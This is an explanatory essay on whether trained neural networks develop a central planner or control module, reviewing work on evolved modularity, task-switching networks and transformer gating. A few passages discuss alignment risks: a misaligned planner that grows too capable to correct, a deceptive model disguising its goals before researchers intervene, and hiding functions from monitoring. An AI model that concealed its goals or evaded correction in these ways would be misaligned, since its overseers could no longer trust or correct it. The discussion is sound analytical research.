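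These tests also do not require planning, because they prescribe the actions and the agent only predicts the outcome. A separate theorem covers environments that the agent can observe completely. There, the agent has to carry out the actions itself, and its choices reveal an approximate model of how the environment responds. A planner could use such a model, but the theorem does not show that the agent contains a planner. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Nayebi suspects that the results point towards a universal architecture for capable agents, but has not proved this.

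### Where the argument is weak

Adjustable rules may handle far more unfamiliar situations than the argument implies. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis gives the example of a language model that can add 3 to "vulpnftj", a word it has never seen, when the prompt gives its value as −1. Ruthenis suggests that the model fills in a ready-made pattern for variables, and that language models do everything with a huge tree of such patterns. On this view, they have no general planner and adapt only in ways their training prepared them for.

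But Ruthenis also concedes that it is very hard to distinguish such a system from a weak general planner by its behaviour. If a large stock of patterns can handle nearly everything people ask, unfamiliar situations put less pressure on training to produce a planner. (Something must still select the right branch of the tree, so a network without a planner might have a controller.)

A system that adapts needs some standard of success, but the standard could vary with the situation. In shard theory, a proposal about how reinforcement learning forms values, reward strengthens whatever processes were active when it arrived. This produces a collection of drives, each tied to the contexts in which it formed. A person might want sugar when biscuits are in sight and approval when friends are watching, without a single objective that covers both. Shard theory challenges the assumption that a general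 planner comes with one objective, but it doesn't rule out a central planner, since several drives could share one.

Another problem with the claim that training will favour planning is that no computer can compare every possible plan. A network might instead consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best. Most of its skill would then lie in the rules that suggested those plans. Strong chess programs combine search with rules that are useful only for winning. If the objective were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, such a program could still search, but many of its rules would be useless. A network could depend just as much on rules that suit its usual goals.

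Other critics doubt that people have a general planning algorithm. On their account, human planning is a set of separate habits that people learn from one another. A school-leaver looks at universities because that is normal, and someone orders food a week ahead because they have learned that people do. The reward comes so long after the decision that the brain could hardly have learned the habit from it directly. Culture has selected habits that tend to achieve goals, so people seem to be better planners than they are.

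This account explains why planning skill can be patchy, but the evidence for it is mostly introspection and everyday examples. It also doesn't easily explain how people solve new problems alone. Someone alone with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire, for example, would probably improve without a teacher. Socially learned habits such as checking one's work might help, but they would not supply the strategy. The account may suit language models better than people, since pretraining gives them vast numbers of human plans to imitate.

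### From general planning to one planner

The ability to plan in any situation does not imply that a network has a central planner. The network must also use the same planning machinery for different tasks and concentrate it in one place. Reuse is plausible because one shared planner takes fewer weights than a separate planner for each task, and Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour compact solutions. Concentration has less support, since planning might use many neurons scattered across the network, as arithmetic does in language models.

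The design of a transformer makes it harder to concentrate planning in one module. Information passes through the layers once for each token, so a search with several steps must either use different layers for different steps or continue over several tokens. A search spread across layers may need similar circuits in several of them, while a search spread across tokens may leave part of the plan only in the text the model writes.

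Ruthenis accepts that several "baby optimizers" might arise in different places, but expects one to displace the others, or all of them to merge, in the limit of infinite training. Real training stops long before that limit. The proposed takeover also depends on the planner leading the network into situations where planning is most useful. During pretraining, a language model has no influence over which text it is trained on next, so this feedback could not start. It could start during reinforcement learning, where the model's actions help determine the situations it encounters.

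### Would a localised planner be good or bad?

People who fear a central planner worry that it would be generally competent but have the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to aim for doors or for red things, and either goal would score perfectly in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a program with the second goal would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door, whereas a collection of reflexes might simply fail.

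In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis also worries that the planner may at first have so little influence that safety methods which ignore it appear to work. By the time it controls enough for researchers to notice, the system may already be too capable to correct.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth sees an opportunity in the same structure. His proposal, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, is to "retarget the search". *the pointer resolution problem* sets out the steps:

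1. Find the model's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process that can work towards different goals.
3. Connect that process directly to the concept.

If researchers could point a model's planner at a goal they chose, they would not need to shape its goal indirectly through rewards. But they would need a search process they can find and redirect, and a concept precise enough to serve as the goal. The model's concept of "what the user wants" might be too vague, even if good enough for ordinary conversation. A deceptive model might also disguise its goals before anyone intervened. Critics prefer methods that remain partly useful when researchers can read only fragments of a model, whereas redirecting half a planner might achieve nothing.

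Another group would like AI systems to be more like brains, in which each region does much the same job from one person to the next and the long-distance wiring is mostly in place before birth. A person whose brain activity was being monitored could learn to feel less fear, but probably could not hide the fear by moving it to another region. In an ordinary neural network, a function can end up almost anywhere, or in several places at once. Supporters of brain-like designs would therefore connect large networks in fixed ways, with narrow channels between them that researchers could monitor. Sceptics reply that flexible intelligence may need large undifferentiated regions, and that fixed wiring does not determine what a network uses it for.

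### What an experimenter would find

Suppose a network can plan a journey, a meal and a move in an unfamiliar board game. An experimenter finds the units that matter most for planning the journey, then removes them or changes the goal they represent. The competing views predict different effects on the other two tasks.

| View | After removing the units | After changing the goal |
|---|---|---|
| One central planner | All planning fails, but practised routines survive | The network pursues the new goal in every task |
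| Planning spread through the network | All plans get slightly worse, and other skills may suffer | Little changes, because other parts still represent the old goal |
| Many context-bound drives | The result depends on whether the drives share a planner | Behaviour changes only where that drive is active |
| Separately learned planning habits | Only similar kinds of planning fail | Only similar kinds of planning follow the new goal |

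Nayebi's theorems predict only that the network's internal state will differ between tasks wherever those tasks have different right answers. This is consistent with all four views, so being able to read the current task from a network's activity would not show which one is correct.

Tracking the network through training would provide another test. Ruthenis's account predicts that planning will spread from a narrow set of tasks to nearby ones and override more and more reflexes. If planning instead consists of separate habits, each kind of planning should improve when the network receives examples of it, with little benefit to the others. Failure to find a central planner early in training would be only weak evidence against the account, because Ruthenis expects the planner to have little influence at first. It would be stronger evidence if a network handled many kinds of unfamiliar situations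 well, but ablation could still impair each of its planning skills without impairing the others.

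## Networks evolved under changing goals and wiring costs

In a very small-scale study, *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that networks facing a changing goal split into separate detectors. According to the argument for a central planner, a changing world should instead push a network towards one general part that can cope with anything new.

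The experiments used simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. A program creates a population of random networks and scores each one on a task. It then fills the next generation mostly with randomly mutated copies of the better networks, and repeats the scoring and copying thousands of times.

### Switching between "and" and "or"

Each network received input from a simulated retina of eight pixels, four across and two down. The left and right halves could each contain an "object", meaning one of a set of patterns. In one version of the experiment, the network always had to answer yes if both halves contained an object. In the other, the goal switched every few generations between "left and right" and "left or right". Both goals involved the same two sub-problems, detecting an object on the left and detecting one on the right. Biologists call these modularly varying goals.

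Networks evolved under switching goals formed one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the two results, while those evolved under a fixed goal had tangled connections without separate modules.

A simple version of that final part shows why this helps. Suppose each of the two detectors sends 1 if it detects its object and −1 if it doesn't. The last unit adds the two signals and an adjustable number b, and outputs yes if the total is zero or more.

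| Object on left | Object on right | Total if b = −1 | Answer | Total if b = 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Yes | No | −1 | No | 1 | Yes |
| No | Yes | −1 | No | 1 | Yes |
| No | No | −3 | No | −1 | No |

The unit computes "and" when b = −1 and "or" when b = 1, so evolution can switch the network to the other goal by changing one number, without changing either detector. A non-modular network may have no single number that does this. If its units respond to patterns that cross the middle of the retina, it may have no signal that means "object on the left". Evolution may then have to change many connections before the network accepts pictures with only one object, and most of those connections also affect pictures it already gets right. After each switch, the descendants of a modular network should recover first and take over the population.

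Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later analysed the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. There is also some evidence from nature: the metabolic networks of bacteria tend to be more modular if their environment changes more often. But as Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) point out in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, nobody knows how many natural environments change in ways that favour modularity, or whether they change often enough to have much effect.

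### The modularity score Q

Researchers usually measure the modularity of such networks with a score called Q. It is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share that would lie inside them by chance:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over all modules. L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside one module, and d is the number of connection ends attached to that module's units. A program searches for the division into modules that gives the highest Q.

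Suppose a network has 22 connections and divides into two equal modules, with 10 connections inside each module and 2 between them. Then 20 of the 22 connections, or 91%, lie inside modules. Each module has 22 of the 44 connection ends, so we would expect 2 × (22/44)² = 50% of the connections to lie inside modules by chance. Q is the difference, 0.41. If half of the connections ran between the modules, Q would be about 0.

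Clune and colleagues used the same retina task and found a median Q of 0.18 with a fixed goal. Switching goals raised it to roughly 0.4 when the goal changed at the most effective rate. (Kashtan and Alon rescaled Q against random networks, so their own scores are not directly comparable.)

Q only counts connections. Two connections that always cancel each other out still count as two, although together they transmit nothing.

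### Modules from connection costs alone

Clune and colleagues then showed that modules can evolve without changing goals. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899 have suggested that the brain's modules could be a side effect of reducing wiring. To test this, the researchers evolved networks on the "left and right" task in two conditions. They ran each condition 50 times, with a population of 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations in each run.

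In the first condition, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible pictures a network classified correctly. In the second, it also favoured networks with shorter connections. The program placed each unit where it would minimise the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, and used that sum as the wiring cost. Selection took this cost into account only 25% of the time, so that performance would matter more than wiring.

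| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect detector for each side | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

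The last two rows come from further runs in which Clune and colleagues changed the goal once for networks that had perfect scores. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted much faster, although they had never been rewarded for adapting.

To explain the result, the researchers searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including many tangled, high-cost ones, so there is no reason for selection on performance alone to favor modules. But among the lower-cost perfect networks, modularity rose as cost fell. This makes sense for the retina task, because a connection from a left pixel to the right detector adds cost without helping the detector, so a network is better off without it. Low-cost networks also have fewer numbers to tune, which may be why they scored slightly better.

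Several checks support this explanation. Counting connections worked about as well as measuring their length, while selecting for a random number instead of low cost did not. Networks still reached a Q of 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the pixels' positions, so the modules did not depend on the left pixels being next to each other. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one didn't produce modules either. But that check covers only one kind of mutation bias, and *Mutation-rules and the evolution of Modularity* (2013), from Alon's group, examines the mutation process as a source of modular structure.

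Another check used a task that doesn't divide into parts, which was to decide whether any four pixels were black. The connection cost raised Q there too, although not as far. A fairly high Q may therefore result from the connection cost alone, which makes it weak evidence that parts of a network do separate jobs.

Networks evolved with both changing goals and a connection cost became more modular than networks evolved with only one of the two. Language models are usually trained without a penalty for connections, but developers can add one, and some researchers do so to make networks easier to understand.

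### Attempts to repeat the results

Switching goals has produced modular networks less reliably than the original experiment suggested. In 2022, a group at the AI Safety Camp (posts collected under McDougall 2022, in *Selection Theorems*) tried to reproduce the retina experiment, using an evolutionary algorithm like the original's but with a simpler method of choosing parents. Their networks did not become modular whether or not the goal switched, and changing the mutation rate, population size or selection method made no difference. They did not repeat Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, which evolved logic circuits.

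The group suspected that two goals were too few. If the same two goals keep alternating, evolution might find a tangled network that needs very little change to switch between them. Such a network could do better than a modular one at this switch but worse at any other. The group also could not rule out that their algorithm had failed to find the modular solutions. The speed of switching may matter as well, since Clune and colleagues did get modules from switching goals, but found the effect weak when the goal changed too slowly.

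To prevent this kind of fine-tuning, McDougall and his collaborators proposed drawing each new goal from a large set that shares the same sub-problems. They also suggested a version for gradient descent. A network would be given two handwritten digits and output a times the first digit plus b times the second, while a and b changed during training. It would not receive a and b as inputs, so it could learn about them only from its errors.

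In an informal test of a similar task, a rough measure of modularity changed by about a fifth compared with training on a fixed sum. This was an average over about four runs. A few other attempts failed to learn anything, and the experimenter was not satisfied with the measure, so the result is weak evidence that switching goals has some effect outside simulated evolution. Salatiello suggests the effect may also explain why networks that learn several tasks become more modular. However, training on many tasks together differs from switching between goals, because the network never has to abandon one goal to satisfy the next.

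Connection costs have not always made learning networks modular. Clune and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which a preference for short connections made learning networks more modular, and a 2001 study in which other learning algorithms did not produce the same result. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), Qian, Liang and Fiete obtained modular wiring with a training penalty based on the random noise in neurons' firing.

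Other conditions can matter more than the wiring. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out that whether an energy-efficient network gives each variable its own neurons depends on the range of the variables' values. The variables do not have to be independent. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) found that trained networks formed modules for context-dependent behaviour only when their input was low-dimensional, varying in few independent ways. It is therefore risky to extrapolate from networks with eight-pixel inputs to language models, whose inputs vary in far more ways.

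### Modules without a goal

Modules can form even in a system that has no task. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, *Nature*, 2025) is about grid cells, which help animals navigate. Each grid cell becomes active at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. The cells are grouped into modules, and the spacing jumps abruptly from one module to the next, even though many properties of the surrounding tissue change smoothly.

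The researchers simulated a strip of neurons that affect only nearby neurons. When the reach of this interaction increased gradually along the strip, the spacing also increased gradually, and no modules appeared. After they added a second, slightly wider interaction with the same reach everywhere, the strip divided into a few modules with sudden jumps between them. Each module was much larger than the reach of either interaction.

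They call this mechanism peak selection. The fixed interaction favours certain spacings, and the graded one determines which spacing grows fastest at each point along the strip. A new module begins where one spacing overtakes another, so smooth variation along the strip produces separate modules. According to MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, the number of modules stays the same if the system grows. Kang and Balasubramanian (2019), in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, had already produced grid-cell modules from a smooth gradient with a different combination of local interactions.

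Khona and colleagues also tested whether the modules worked independently by feeding the same movement signal to the whole strip. The activity pattern in each module shifted separately from its neighbours'. Yet the connections were as continuous across the boundaries as within the modules, so one could not tell where a module ended from a map of the wiring alone.

Peak selection depends on neurons having neighbours. The neurons in a transformer layer have no positions relative to one another, so the mechanism has no obvious counterpart there.

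### Does the last unit direct the others?

None of these researchers reported a part that directed the others, and one could hardly have evolved in the retina experiments. The networks received only eight pixels as input, so they had no way to tell which goal was in force. When the goal changed, mutation and selection rewired the networks over several generations until they gave the right answers again. A controller would have to switch between goals within a single network, without changing its wiring.

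The unit that combines left and right is the only plausible candidate for a central control module, and it is easy to locate. But it serves just two closely related goals, and it doesn't select anything. Both detectors run on every picture, and the unit uses both results whether it computes "and" or "or". In Clune and colleagues' networks, signals travel only from each layer to the next, so the last unit could not influence the detectors. In Salatiello's terms, it is an aggregation function, which combines the outputs of modules, not a router. Removing it would leave the network without any answer, so the damage would not be selective.

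The example would be closer to cognitive control if the network had a ninth input, set to −1 for "and" and 1 for "or", which the last unit used in place of b. The network could then follow either goal without rewiring, much as the Stroop network follows an instruction. It still wouldn't need to select between its detectors unless it had goals such as "report only the left side", which require it to ignore a working detector whose answer may be wrong for the current goal.

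McDougall and his collaborators considered training an agent to move around a simple two-dimensional world while repeatedly changing its objective. Every objective would require the same navigation skills. If the retina result carried over, the agent might develop one module for navigation and another for its current objective. They called the idea vague and expected it to take many months to reach, if it was feasible at all.

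## Small networks trained on cognitive tasks

The retina networks could change goals only by evolving new wiring. A person in a psychology experiment can switch tasks within seconds, and several research groups have trained small networks to do the same. These networks keep their weights fixed during a switch, so either their activity or their input must indicate the current task.

### A prefrontal layer that learned its own rules

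The modellers chose what each control unit in the Stroop network stood for. *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control* (Rougier, Noelle and colleagues, 2005) describes a network with a prefrontal layer whose units came to represent different things through training.

The network received pictures of objects that varied in colour, size, shape, position and texture. Its four tasks were to name a feature, judge whether two objects matched, pick the smaller value and pick the larger one. Only one of these dimensions mattered at a time, so when it was shape, the right name for a large blue circle was "circle". The relevant dimension stayed the same for 200 trials and then changed. Sometimes a cue identified it, and sometimes the network had to find it by trial and error.

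One group of units, representing the back of the brain, linked pictures to responses. The prefrontal layer had 30 units that could stay active across trials and excite the rest of the network. A gating unit controlled when their activity could change, using the same prediction error that Miller and Cohen attribute to dopamine. After an unexpected reward, the gate held the current prefrontal pattern in place. If an expected reward did not arrive, the gate released the pattern and briefly suppressed the units that had been active, so that other units could replace them.

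Suppose the relevant dimension changes from shape to colour without warning. The network keeps naming shapes and stops getting rewards, so the gate clears the "shape" units. If the "size" units become active next, the network makes another error and the gate clears them too. Once the "colour" units become active, the network answers correctly and the gate keeps those units on, so the network has changed its rule without changing any weights.

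There were no "shape" or "colour" units at first, because the prefrontal connections started out random. Rougier and colleagues measured how rule-like each unit became by comparing its connections with each of the five dimensions:

rule score = best match with one dimension / sum of the matches with all five

A unit scores 1 if it connects equally to every colour and to nothing else, and 1/5, or 0.2, if it connects equally to everything, because it then matches all five dimensions equally well. After training on all four tasks, each prefrontal unit represented all the values of just one dimension.

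The gate helped to produce this result by keeping the same prefrontal units active while colour was relevant, even as the objects changed from red to blue to green. Learning therefore connected those units to all the colours. Networks without a gate tended to activate a different pattern for each picture and to memorise particular combinations of pictures and responses.

To test whether the rules were useful, the researchers trained the networks on 324 of the 1,024 possible feature combinations and tested them on pictures they had not seen in the same task. The full network got about 85% right. Networks with the same number of units but different designs made about three times as many errors. These included networks with ordinary recurrent connections and one with a prefrontal layer but no gate.

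Breadth of training mattered at least as much. When the full network learned only two of the tasks, over the same number of training trials, it made more than four times as many errors, which implies that it got fewer than 40% right. With two tasks, a network can use separate sets of units for "colour when naming" and "colour when matching". This becomes less efficient as tasks are added, so training favours units that serve all of them.

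Rougier and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between rule scores and performance on new pictures. They calculated it from only four combinations of network and training, so it adds little to the direct comparisons.

They then removed prefrontal units. For a simulated Stroop task, they had trained the network on one dimension a quarter as often as on the others, to make responding to it the weaker habit. Removing 30% of the prefrontal units mainly slowed responses to this dimension. In a simulated card-sorting task, larger lesions made the network keep using the old rule much more often, while other errors increased less. Patients with frontal damage show similar problems.

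The prefrontal layer therefore meets the criteria of selection and selective damage. It only partly meets the breadth criterion, because its four tasks all require attention to one dimension of a picture. It has a clear location, but only because the researchers put it there. The experiment shows how a control module can learn its rules, but does not show that a network will develop such a module by itself. A network with the same training but no prefrontal layer developed essentially no rule-like units. This is evidence against spontaneous centralisation, but it comes from only one small network, trained with a brain-inspired method that differs from ordinary gradient descent.

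### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with no special control layer on 20 related tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) describes and extends their results. The tasks resemble those that neuroscientists give to monkeys. For example, a network might have to respond in the direction of a stimulus, respond in the opposite direction, or remember the direction until it receives a signal to respond.

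*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* uses Yang and colleagues' architecture, which has 256 recurrent units. The network receives two stimuli through two rings of 32 input units, where each position represents a direction, and produces its response through a third ring. Another input signals when the network should wait.

Yang and colleagues sorted the recurrent units by their task variance, which is how much a unit's activity changes from one stimulus to another within a task. To compare units, one can divide each unit's variance in a task by its highest variance in any task:

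relative variance = variance in this task / highest variance in any task

The following values are invented.

| Unit | Remember, then point | Remember, then point away | React at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Units 1 and 2 belong to the same cluster because both vary in the memory tasks, while unit 3 belongs to another. In the real network, setting a cluster's output to zero impaired all the tasks that needed a particular computation and left other tasks unaffected.

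The clusters are specialised modules that researchers can locate, and each serves only related tasks. If one were a central controller, removing it should have affected all 20 tasks, but the damage was selective. Nothing in these results indicates that one cluster selects among the others.

Task variance is also a poor tool for finding a controller, because it finds units that process stimuli and may miss units that only hold a goal. For example, a unit that stayed on throughout every "point away" trial and off in all other tasks would carry the rule perfectly. But its task variance would be zero, because its activity wouldn't vary between stimuli within any task.

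#### Why the activation function matters

The clusters also depended on the activation function, which converts a unit's summed input into its output. Driscoll and colleagues found clear clusters of units in networks whose activity could not fall below zero, but not in networks that used the tanh function, which gives outputs between −1 and 1.

Two computations interfere least if their activity patterns are orthogonal, which means that multiplying the patterns unit by unit and adding up the results gives zero. If activity can be negative, two patterns can be orthogonal while using exactly the same units:

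(1, 1) and (1, −1): 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

If activity can't be negative, no term in the sum can cancel another. The total is zero only if no unit is active in both patterns:

(1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1): 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0

Non-negative activity pushes separate computations into separate units, as does the penalty on high activity that Driscoll and colleagues used in training. They found that tanh networks had similar clusters of tasks, but each computation occupied its own direction in the network's activity instead of its own units. Searching only for groups of neurons would have missed this modular organisation.

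### A memory ring that several tasks share

Driscoll and colleagues wanted to know why removing a cluster damaged some tasks and not others. They studied networks with 15 tasks and found that tasks shared what they call dynamical motifs, recurring patterns of activity that each carry out a particular computation. A network's activity h changes according to this rule, if one leaves out the noise:

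τ · dh/dt = −h + σ(W·h + s + r + b)

τ sets how fast the activity changes, W contains the connections between units, s is the effect of the stimulus and the waiting signal, b is a constant, and σ is the activation function. The term r comes from the rule input, which has 15 switches, one for each task. On each trial the experimenter turns on one of them, and it adds a learned amount to the input of every unit. This is like the goal input g in the Stroop network, except that training sets a different amount for each unit.

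With a constant input, the network may settle into a fixed point, a pattern of activity that no longer changes (dh/dt = 0). In a network trained to store a direction, the fixed points can form a ring, with each point representing one direction. Activity stays at that point after the stimulus has gone, so the network holds the direction in memory.

One of their networks learned two memory tasks and used the same ring for both. In MemoryPro the network must eventually respond in the direction of the stimulus, and in MemoryAnti it must respond in the opposite direction. If the stimulus points to 40°, the correct response is 40° in MemoryPro and 220° in MemoryAnti.

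1. Before the stimulus appears, the rule input moves the network's activity to a starting point that suits the task.
2. While the stimulus is on, activity moves towards a different fixed point in each task, because the rule input has shifted an unstable fixed point that separates the two routes.
3. When the stimulus disappears, activity settles on the ring. It is near 40° in MemoryPro and near 220° in MemoryAnti, so the network is already storing its response.
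4. When the waiting signal ends, the ring tilts and the stored direction drives the output.

The last step explains how the network can remember a response without making it too early. The ring is like a hoop, and the output is like height above a table. While the hoop lies flat, every point on it has the same height, so the stored direction has no effect on the output. Once the hoop tilts, height varies around it, so the stored direction affects the output.

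To check that the two tasks used the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues blended the tasks' rule inputs in small steps, from 100% of one to 100% of the other. The ring was present at every step and moved smoothly. This is good evidence that the tasks share the ring. A break would be weaker evidence against sharing, as they acknowledge, because another way of blending the inputs might have avoided it.

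Tasks still shared motifs when the researchers trained networks nearly ten times as large and without noise, which suggests that limited capacity doesn't explain the sharing. They suspect that it comes from overlap between the tasks, possibly helped by gradient descent. Some tasks, such as judging whether two stimuli match, needed unusual computations and had motifs of their own.

Each ablation affected one motif. Removing one cluster largely prevented the ring from tilting, which impaired delayed responses but hardly changed how the network processed the stimulus. Removing the cluster for opposite responses made little difference to responses in the direction of the stimulus. The motifs are reusable, but each performs a particular computation. The ring serves several memory tasks, so it partly meets the breadth criterion. However, it does not select among other processes, and removing it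 would not leave the skills intact while disrupting the choice between them.

### Whether the rule input replaces a controller

The rule input mostly determines which motifs the network uses. Driscoll and colleagues showed this by training networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then freezing all the existing weights. They added a new switch to the rule input and trained only its connections to the recurrent units. In a network of 256 units, this meant training 256 weights while the 65,536 connections between the units stayed fixed. The network learned MemoryAnti quickly by combining its existing motifs for opposite directions and for memory.

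Earlier training on just two tasks, each with one of the necessary motifs, worked about as well as training on all 14. Without practice at opposite responses, learning was slower and less reliable, and an untrained network did worse still. The rule input can therefore combine skills in new ways, but this works much better when the network has already learned those skills. Yang and colleagues had already shown that a network could do some new tasks without further training if its rule input was a suitable sum of existing ones.

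The rule input looks very much like a central controller if one counts it as part of the network. It has a known location, serves all 15 tasks and determines which motifs the network uses. Nobody reported the effect of switching it off, but without it the network could not reliably tell apart tasks with identical stimuli.

But the experimenter supplies this controller by choosing the goal and keeping the signal on throughout the trial. Training only has to find connections that give the signal the right effect. The recurrent units don't need a part that works out the goal or holds it, so the absence of one is weak evidence about whether it would form if the network had to do both itself.

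The prefrontal layer in Rougier and colleagues' network had a larger role. In blocks without a cue, it had to hold the relevant dimension between trials, and the gate had to find a new one when the relevant dimension changed. Even in these blocks, an external input always indicated whether the task was naming, matching or comparing. Their simulated Stroop task cued the relevant dimension, so the card-sorting task is the better test of whether the network could select a rule itself.

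A useful variation on Driscoll and colleagues' experiment would turn off the rule input before the stimulus appears, so the network would have to store the rule as well as the stimulus direction. If it learned to do this, researchers could test whether one group of units held the rules for all 15 tasks, and whether removing that group left the individual skills intact. A harder version would express each rule in several ways, as people do when they instruct a language model, so the network would have to map them all to the same task.

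Animals also seem to reuse patterns of neural activity across tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks. They found that the same patterns of activity represented task information in more than one task, though each task used them in its own way. An experimenter can't connect a switch to all of a monkey's neurons, so the monkey's brain has to produce the selecting signal itself.

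### Gates in a small transformer

In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer would learn gating, which many neuroscientists think controls human working memory. An input gate determines what enters memory and where it is stored, and an output gate determines which stored item affects the next response. For example, someone asked to book a dinner and do some shopping needs to store the two requests separately, then recall only the dinner request when choosing a restaurant.

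In the task, two registers each hold one symbol. At every step the model receives an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), a register name and a symbol. It must output whether the symbol matches the one already in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. In the following example, register A starts with R and register B with T.

| Step | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | Contents afterwards |
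|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store | A | K | Different | A: K, B: T |
| 2 | Store | A | M | Different | A: M, B: T |
| 3 | Ignore | A | K | Different | A: M, B: T |
| 4 | Store | B | K | Different | A: M, B: K |
| 5 | Ignore | A | M | Same | A: M, B: K |

To answer correctly at step 5, the model has to use step 2, because step 1 is out of date, the model should ignore step 3, and step 4 concerns the other register. Simple shortcuts do not work well enough. Always answering "different" is correct 66% of the time. Answering "same" whenever the symbol has ever entered that register is correct 80% of the time, but fails at step 3 because K is no longer in the register.

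The model was tiny, with two layers of two attention heads each and no feed-forward neurons. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. The better they match, the more information it copies from that position:

attention to step j = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σ exp(q · k)

Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key for step j, and the sum covers all the steps the head can attend to. If the match scores at step 5 were 3, 6, 0 and 0 for the four earlier steps, step 2 would receive about 95% of the attention among them. (These scores are invented.)

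Traylor and colleagues found that the first layer gathered the instruction, register and symbol of each step into one position. The second layer built its keys from this information. Steps marked "ignore" received 0.4% of its attention on average, compared with 86.8% for steps marked "store", so the keys worked as input gates. The queries worked as output gates, favouring steps that concerned the relevant register.

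The researchers tested this with path patching, a more precise form of activation patching that changes the signal along one chosen route through the model. They ran a second version of a sequence with "store" changed to "ignore" at the crucial step, then copied only that step's second-layer keys into the original run. In the example, this would lower the score of step 2 from 6 to 0, and most of the attention would move to step 1. The model would then compare M with K and answer "different". Attention moved away from the altered step in every test. When the researchers changed only the register in the query, the model attended to the symbol stored in the other register.

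This is strong causal evidence that the trained model used gates, but it came from a model the researchers had chosen because it made no errors. They therefore trained 20 more models with the same design and data, changing only the random starting weights. Five reached 100% accuracy, and three of these passed both patching tests before the middle of training. The other 15 were between 94% and 99.99% accurate, but many failed the tests, with scores as low as 49%. These models may have relied on less robust strategies. In many runs, the patching scores rose sharply as the training error fell, as if the gating mechanism had formed suddenly.

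Gating was useful for this task, but training did not reliably produce it. In Brown University's *Carney researchers show that large language models can reproduce mechanisms*, Ellie Pavlick, one of the researchers, suggests that gating may be a natural solution and asks which pressures might make it inevitable. In the additional runs, this task and amount of training were not enough to make it inevitable. The university also calls the model "ChatGPT-like", which is true of its basic design but not of its size or training. The researchers did not test the model with more registers or with symbols that were absent from its training.

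The gates meet the location criterion, since researchers can trace them to the keys and queries of the second layer. They do not meet the breadth criterion, because the model had only one task. They partly meet the selection criterion, because they select stored information but not other processes. The selective damage criterion remains untested, and the model had no separate routine behaviour that an ablation could have spared.

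The task also left little for a controller to do. The goal was always to compare two symbols, so training could build it into the weights. The experimenter supplied the words "store" and "ignore", and each affected only the key for its own step. Each item in memory carried its own label, so this form of control did not need a central controller, or any other part of the model, to keep a goal active.

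### When separate wiring leads to separate jobs

If networks don't develop separate parts on their own, designers can try to impose them. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman did this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They connected two modules, each a small recurrent network, with a limited number of links. In the basic version, each module received a picture of one handwritten digit. The whole network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even, as opposed to one of each.

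The work divides neatly. Each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, "odd" or "even". If p is the share of possible links between the modules that exist, the modularity score introduced for the retina networks becomes:

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

With two equal modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5. Each module had 25 neurons, so there were 625 possible links in each direction. If 10% of these existed, Q would be 0.41. Even at such high values, the modules were only weakly specialised. Each carried a good deal of information about the other's digit, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. With larger modules of 100 neurons, Béna and Goodman found in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) that two of their three measures began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the links existed.

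The measures were different ways of finding out which digit a module handled. One was how well a separate reader could learn to identify each digit from the module's activity. Another was which digit became harder to identify when the module was switched off. A third was whether the module's activity stayed similar when only one digit changed. The measures gave broadly similar results, so the weak specialisation was probably not due to a bad measure.

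Limiting the network's resources was the most reliable way to increase specialisation, but which resource mattered most depended on the design. When each module received its own digit, limiting the number of links mattered most. When both modules received both digits, limiting the number of neurons mattered more, because the modules specialised once neither was large enough to recognise both digits alone. A narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the output also increased specialisation, as did a shared output.

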